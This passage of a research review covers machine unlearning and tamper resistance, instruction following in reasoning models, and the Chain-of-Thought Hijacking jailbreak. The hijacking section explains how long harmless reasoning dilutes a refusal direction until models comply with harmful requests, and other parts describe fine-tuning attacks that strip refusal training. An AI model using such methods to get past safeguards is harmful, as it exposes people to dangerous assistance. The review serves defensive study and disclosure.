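The review's strongest argument is that current methods often don't remove the knowledge at all. Barez and colleagues cite several experimental papers in which supposedly forgotten knowledge came back after light fine-tuning, in some cases on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text. They think this happens because most methods mask a capability and leave the patterns behind it largely untouched. If the masking is weak, almost any further training could disturb it.

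Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that even unlearning that looks perfect can fail in this way. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically the same, even on Korean text, so the bilingual model seemed to have lost its Korean. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model did. A third model, trained from random parameters to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

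That third model suggests a remedy called distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then distil the result into a new model. The new model mostly doesn't pick up the masked knowledge, because that knowledge no longer affects the outputs it copies. In their experiments, the new models relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly, and in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never had it.

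Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The damage step is

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the unlearned model's parameters, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, with $\alpha = 0.6$ each parameter keeps 40% of its value and gains some noise, and with $\alpha = 1$ nothing of the old model is left. More damage costs more to repair but makes relearning harder. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computing power and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

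Most of these tests used very small models and simple skills such as Korean or multiplication, though UNDO also helped on the WMDP benchmark. The initial unlearning also has to go well. When representation misdirection was used to remove multiplication and division, it reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, compared with 80% for a rival method, and distilling the model it produced worked less well.

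Filtering has had the most demanding test. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, over 10,000 steps, and the models still substantially resisted learning the material. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to representation misdirection. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with hazardous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps would not find 10,000 much harder, and they expect obtaining good training data to be the greater obstacle.

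The effects of filtering and distillation seem to last because the final model's parameters never held the dangerous knowledge, or held it only before they were heavily damaged. So the methods that work best mostly build a new model without the knowledge instead of removing it from an old one. Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal co-wrote both the review and *Deep Ignorance*.

Safeguards that leave the knowledge in place did much worse in a large comparison. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open models in nine ways and searched for the most damaging settings for each. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, and each model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the score.

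Five of the models had extra protection. One defence was TAR, a form of adversarial training. A review by Barez and colleagues had listed adversarial training methods as "robust to model modification". TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack the protected model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected one. This fits the review's other comment, that such defences involve major trade-offs with ordinary performance.

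Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests, which is a separate safeguard from lacking the knowledge to answer them. Their results therefore don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, and are weak evidence on whether unlearning could ever remove knowledge. They do show how easy it is to undo training that only governs behaviour. Some defences were useful against a much weaker attack. One of them, after tuning, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07.

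### Repeated requests

Developers usually have to unlearn more than once because privacy requests keep arriving, and each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have damaged. If each request removed 2% of a model's remaining performance, the model would have $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, of its original performance after 20 requests. Barez and colleagues cite research on sequential requests to support the general problem. They also suggest that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining could make a model resist later changes, but they cite no source for this.

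They raise the possibility of handling several requests together. If a batch of five did no more damage than a single request, the same 20 requests would take four rounds and leave about 92%. That assumption would need to be tested. Filtering can't help with a request that arrives after pretraining unless the developer trains a new model. Removing a dangerous capability will probably take repeated rounds anyway, because developers will keep finding forms of it that their first forget corpus didn't cover.

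## Does longer reasoning weaken obedience and refusal?

Fu studied reasoning models in two 2025 papers with different co-authors. The MathIF paper reports that these models follow instructions less well as their reasoning gets longer, and *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports that they also refuse harmful requests less reliably.

### How MathIF scores obedience

MathIF consists of 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school word problems to competition questions. Each comes with one, two or three instructions about the form of the response, such as staying under a word limit, answering in Chinese or avoiding commas. A short program can check every instruction. For a problem with $n$ instructions, Fu and colleagues calculate two scores:

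$$\text{HAcc} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(C_i), \qquad \text{SAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(C_i).$$

$\mathbb{I}(C_i)$ is 1 if the response satisfies instruction $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a problem asks for fewer than 500 words, no commas and a specific closing phrase. A model writes 300 words and ends with that phrase, but uses a comma. Its soft accuracy (SAcc) is 2/3, because it followed two instructions out of three. Its hard accuracy (HAcc) is $1 \times 0 \times 1 = 0$. A separate score records whether the mathematical answer is right.

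Fu and colleagues tested 23 open models. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions 50.71% of the time. Size was a poor predictor of performance, with Qwen3-4B scoring 44.05% and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scoring 41.43%. Adding the instructions also lowered accuracy on the math problems, from 71.43% to 64.29% for Qwen3-14B and from 59.76% to 36.43% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

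### Is there a trade-off with mathematical ability?

Fu and colleagues conclude that models often become less obedient as their reasoning improves. Across all 23 models, however, the more obedient ones tended to be better at mathematics, with a correlation of about 0.77 between hard accuracy and mathematical accuracy. Qwen3-14B, the most obedient, tied for second place in mathematics without added instructions. More capable models are probably better at both, so there could still be a trade-off within any one model.

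Two of the paper's arguments for a trade-off are weak. One is that, in four models, fewer responses were both correct and obedient than were only correct or only obedient. This would happen even if correctness and obedience were unrelated. One small DeepSeek model was correct on 31.67% of the problems and fully obedient on 17.14%, so by chance alone about 5% of its responses would be both, 12% only obedient and 26% only correct.

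The other argument is that obedience was lower in responses with longer reasoning. But models tend to reason for longer on hard problems, and obedience was highest on the easiest set, so difficulty could explain both the long reasoning and the broken instructions.

Experiments that deliberately change the length of reasoning are better evidence. In one, Fu and colleagues made a small model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. On the easiest problems, its soft accuracy fell as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight. This rules out difficulty as the cause, but forced continuations may not resemble the longer reasoning a model does when a problem requires it.

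In another experiment, they gave the same small model further reinforcement learning with different caps on response length. A response that went over the cap earned no reward, so the model learned to be brief when the cap was low.

| Cap during training | Hard accuracy (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.32 |
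| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 39.82 |

The mathematics score rose by 11 points from the lowest cap to the highest, while hard accuracy fell by almost 5 points, or 20 of the 420 problems. The trade-off wasn't steady across the caps, since the model with the 4,000-token cap beat the 8,000-token one on both measures. It scored about 4 points higher than the original model in mathematics, and its hard accuracy was lower by a single MathIF problem.

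Fine-tuning on long worked solutions cut the hard accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 15.95% to 7.86%, while reinforcement learning without that step cut it only to 10.48%. When Fu and colleagues added a small reward for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer, hard accuracy recovered to 14.52%, and the mathematics score was 24.80%, still well above the original model's 13.59%. None of this training rewarded the model for following the user's instructions, so the model may simply have forgotten a skill that training neglected, rather than faced a conflict between reasoning and obedience.

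Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts more distance between the instruction and the answer, which may "dilute the model's attention" to the instruction. To test this, they repeated the instruction after the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy, the share of problems on which it followed every instruction, rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, but the share it solved correctly fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The gain fits their explanation, but repeating an instruction also emphasizes it. Testing a version with the instruction repeated before the reasoning would have helped separate the two effects.

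### Results from other tests

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported a similar problem in the same month as MathIF. They asked models to reason step by step before answering IFEval, a set of 541 everyday requests with checkable instructions. Scores fell for 13 of 14 models, with Llama-3-8B dropping from 75.2% to 59.0%. They also found that models that reasoned first paid less attention to the words of the instruction while writing an answer, which supports the explanation in MathIF.

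The losses were much smaller in models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it. Generating more text didn't always lower scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6% when it answered directly, 57.7% when it reasoned step by step, and 74.3% when Li and colleagues also had it review its reasoning and draft answer.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made a cleaner comparison by running the same models on IFEval with thinking on and off. All five Qwen3 models scored lower with thinking on, by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. Of four Hunyuan models from Tencent, three improved and one stayed the same. Thinking helped with instructions that need planning, such as counting something across the whole response, and hurt with exact details, such as leaving out commas. Much of the harm disappeared when answers of similar length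 were compared, since a longer answer has more places for a mistake. The length of the reasoning itself predicted little.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning rather than their answer, such as to reason in French or entirely in capital letters. Six open models complied 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the main response. Distance from the instruction is a poor explanation for the low compliance, because the reasoning begins soon after the instruction. Kwon and colleagues suspect the cause is that training rewards correct final answers, largely regardless of how the reasoning is written.

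They also found less compliance on harder problem sets, even after adjusting for reasoning length. The evidence is modest because each model's correlation came from only five sets, but it makes difficulty a more plausible explanation for part of the pattern in MathIF.

Training can fix much of the problem that ReasonIF measures. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) located the first place where a model's reasoning broke an instruction, corrected a token or two, and let the model continue from there. They then trained the model mainly on these corrections. Qwen3-32B's compliance on ReasonIF rose from 13% to 97%, while its accuracy on the same problems without the instructions fell from 96% to 95%. Compliance rose only from 2% to 34% on kinds of instruction that weren't in the training. A variant that used a fixed set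 of corrections reached 68% on those kinds but lost 4 points on olympiad mathematics.

The clearest evidence against a general rule that more thinking means less obedience comes from newer models. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested conversations of four to ten user turns in which the final response had to satisfy up to three format instructions. These are the shares of tasks in which the models satisfied all of them:

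| Model | Least reasoning (%) | Most reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.3 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.7 | 23.1 |

The Qwen3.5 models' responses grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000, and the models became much more obedient. The 14 models in the study also followed instructions from the first turn as reliably as those from the last, so distance had no visible effect over conversations of this length. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan with the instructions in mind and check its work. That may explain the difference from MathIF, where a model has a mathematics problem to think about and may devote little of its reasoning to the instructions.

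OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed no harm from extra reasoning in an easier test. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), agents did office tasks in which they were not allowed to use one tool. They followed this rule in all 840 runs, at both the lowest and the highest reasoning setting tested. Because they never broke it, the test couldn't detect small differences between the settings.

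### What happens to the refusal signal

Zhao and colleagues found that long harmless reasoning made four commercial models from 2025 comply with 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in a 100-request test. They looked for the cause in Qwen3-14B, an open model whose activations they could measure.

Their measure, the refusal component, shows how far an activation points along the refusal direction. It is the inner product

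$$R = \langle h_{\text{last}}, v_{\text{refusal}} \rangle,$$

where $h_{\text{last}}$ is the activation at the last token of the input and $v_{\text{refusal}}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. With only two dimensions, the direction might be $(0.6, 0.8)$. An activation of $(5, 10)$ would then have a refusal component of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$. If the activation changed to $(5, 5)$, the component would fall to 7. A larger value means a stronger signal to refuse.

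Removing the refusal direction from Qwen3-14B's activations raised its compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding the direction lowered its compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the length of the harmless puzzle reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the refusal component for harmful requests fell in the model's later layers. The model's attention to the harmful words also fell relative to its attention to the puzzle.

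They call this "refusal dilution". In their account, harmful words strengthen the refusal signal and harmless words weaken it. If the harmful words are a small enough part of what the model attends to, the signal becomes too weak to cause a refusal. MathIF explains broken instructions in much the same way, with the user's instruction in place of the harmful words. It puts more weight on distance, while refusal dilution is about the share of attention.

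### How strong is the evidence for dilution?

The fall in the refusal component was measured directly, but the evidence that attention causes it is weaker. Because of limited computer memory, Zhao and colleagues measured attention only up to 4,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the length of the longest reasoning in the other experiment.

Their attention measure is also likely to fall as the puzzle gets longer, regardless of how the model treats the harmful words. It divides the total attention on the harmful words by the total attention on the puzzle. Suppose a model gives every token equal attention and the request has 20 harmful tokens. With 1,000 puzzle tokens the ratio is 0.02, and with 4,000 it is 0.005. The ratio therefore depends on length, although Zhao and colleagues say that it removes the influence of length. A falling ratio is consistent with dilution, but it doesn't show that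 the model has become less sensitive to each harmful word.

They also switched off 60 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They chose heads whose attention to the harmful words fell as the reasoning got longer. Refusals dropped sharply, much more than when they switched off heads at random. So these heads matter for refusal, but this doesn't show that long reasoning weakens refusal by affecting them. A stronger test would be to restore the heads' normal output during long reasoning and check whether the refusals came back.

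It's also unclear how much the effect depends on reasoning. The refusal component comes from the last token of the input, so the measurement doesn't distinguish a chain of thought the model writes from other long, harmless text. Zhao and colleagues found no clear trend when they varied the reasoning setting of GPT-5-mini on 50 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 36 requests at the minimal setting, 38 at low and 34 at high. They note that this setting may not directly control reasoning length. They also acknowledge that the automated judges used to score the results can overestimate or underestimate refusals.

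In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that a chain of thought can also protect a refusal. They altered the activations of a DeepSeek model to turn its refusals into compliance. This worked in 39% of cases when they kept the model's original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning while its activations were altered. Refusal in this model therefore depends on the written reasoning as well as the activations, and the reasoning's content may matter more than its length.

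### Teaching a model to reason about safety rules

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, uses reasoning to strengthen refusals. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the usual steps:

1. Give a reasoning model a request along with the safety rules that apply to it, and collect its reasoning and response.
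2. Use a reward model to discard poor examples, and remove the rules from the rest.
3. Fine-tune a model on these examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them.
4. Often, continue with reinforcement learning.

*STAR-1* (2025) calls the approach effective but notes that earlier work had not published concrete rules or data. The paper supplies rules for eight categories of harm.

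Zhao and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea that more reasoning makes a model safer. But the two findings are compatible. Deliberative alignment trains a model to think about the safety of a request, while the attack makes it think at length about something else. The training evidently isn't enough on its own. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for its o-series models, and o4-mini, a later model in that series, complied with 94% of the harmful requests in Zhao and colleagues' test.

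Pathmanathan and Huang found another limit when they used larger reasoning models to train smaller ones in this way. The smaller models kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training, but for many of the requests that a model answered unsafely once, most of its answers over eight attempts were safe. Unsafe answers tended to produce activations closer to those of the original model.

They used this pattern to choose, from eight answers, the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. On three sets of jailbreaks, this reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%. It also lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%, more than the "minimal loss" they mention in their abstract. Writing eight answers to every request also takes much more computation than writing one.

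### Disclosure and defences

Before publishing, Zhao and colleagues told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI about the weakness and gave them the prompts, code and logs. All four acknowledged the report, and several were evaluating fixes when the paper came out.

The paper proposes three defences but reports no tests of them: monitoring the refusal signal across a model's layers, penalizing its dilution, and making the model attend to harmful words however long the reasoning gets. A *Fortune* article, *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025), mentions "early tests" in which a defence of this kind restored safety without making the model much less useful, but gives no figures. A search found no later published test. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that monitoring activations alone could miss part of the problem, since the written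 reasoning can still lead the model to comply after its activations return to normal. In their experiment, reasoning the model wrote while its activations were altered kept 48% of the effect after the alteration stopped.
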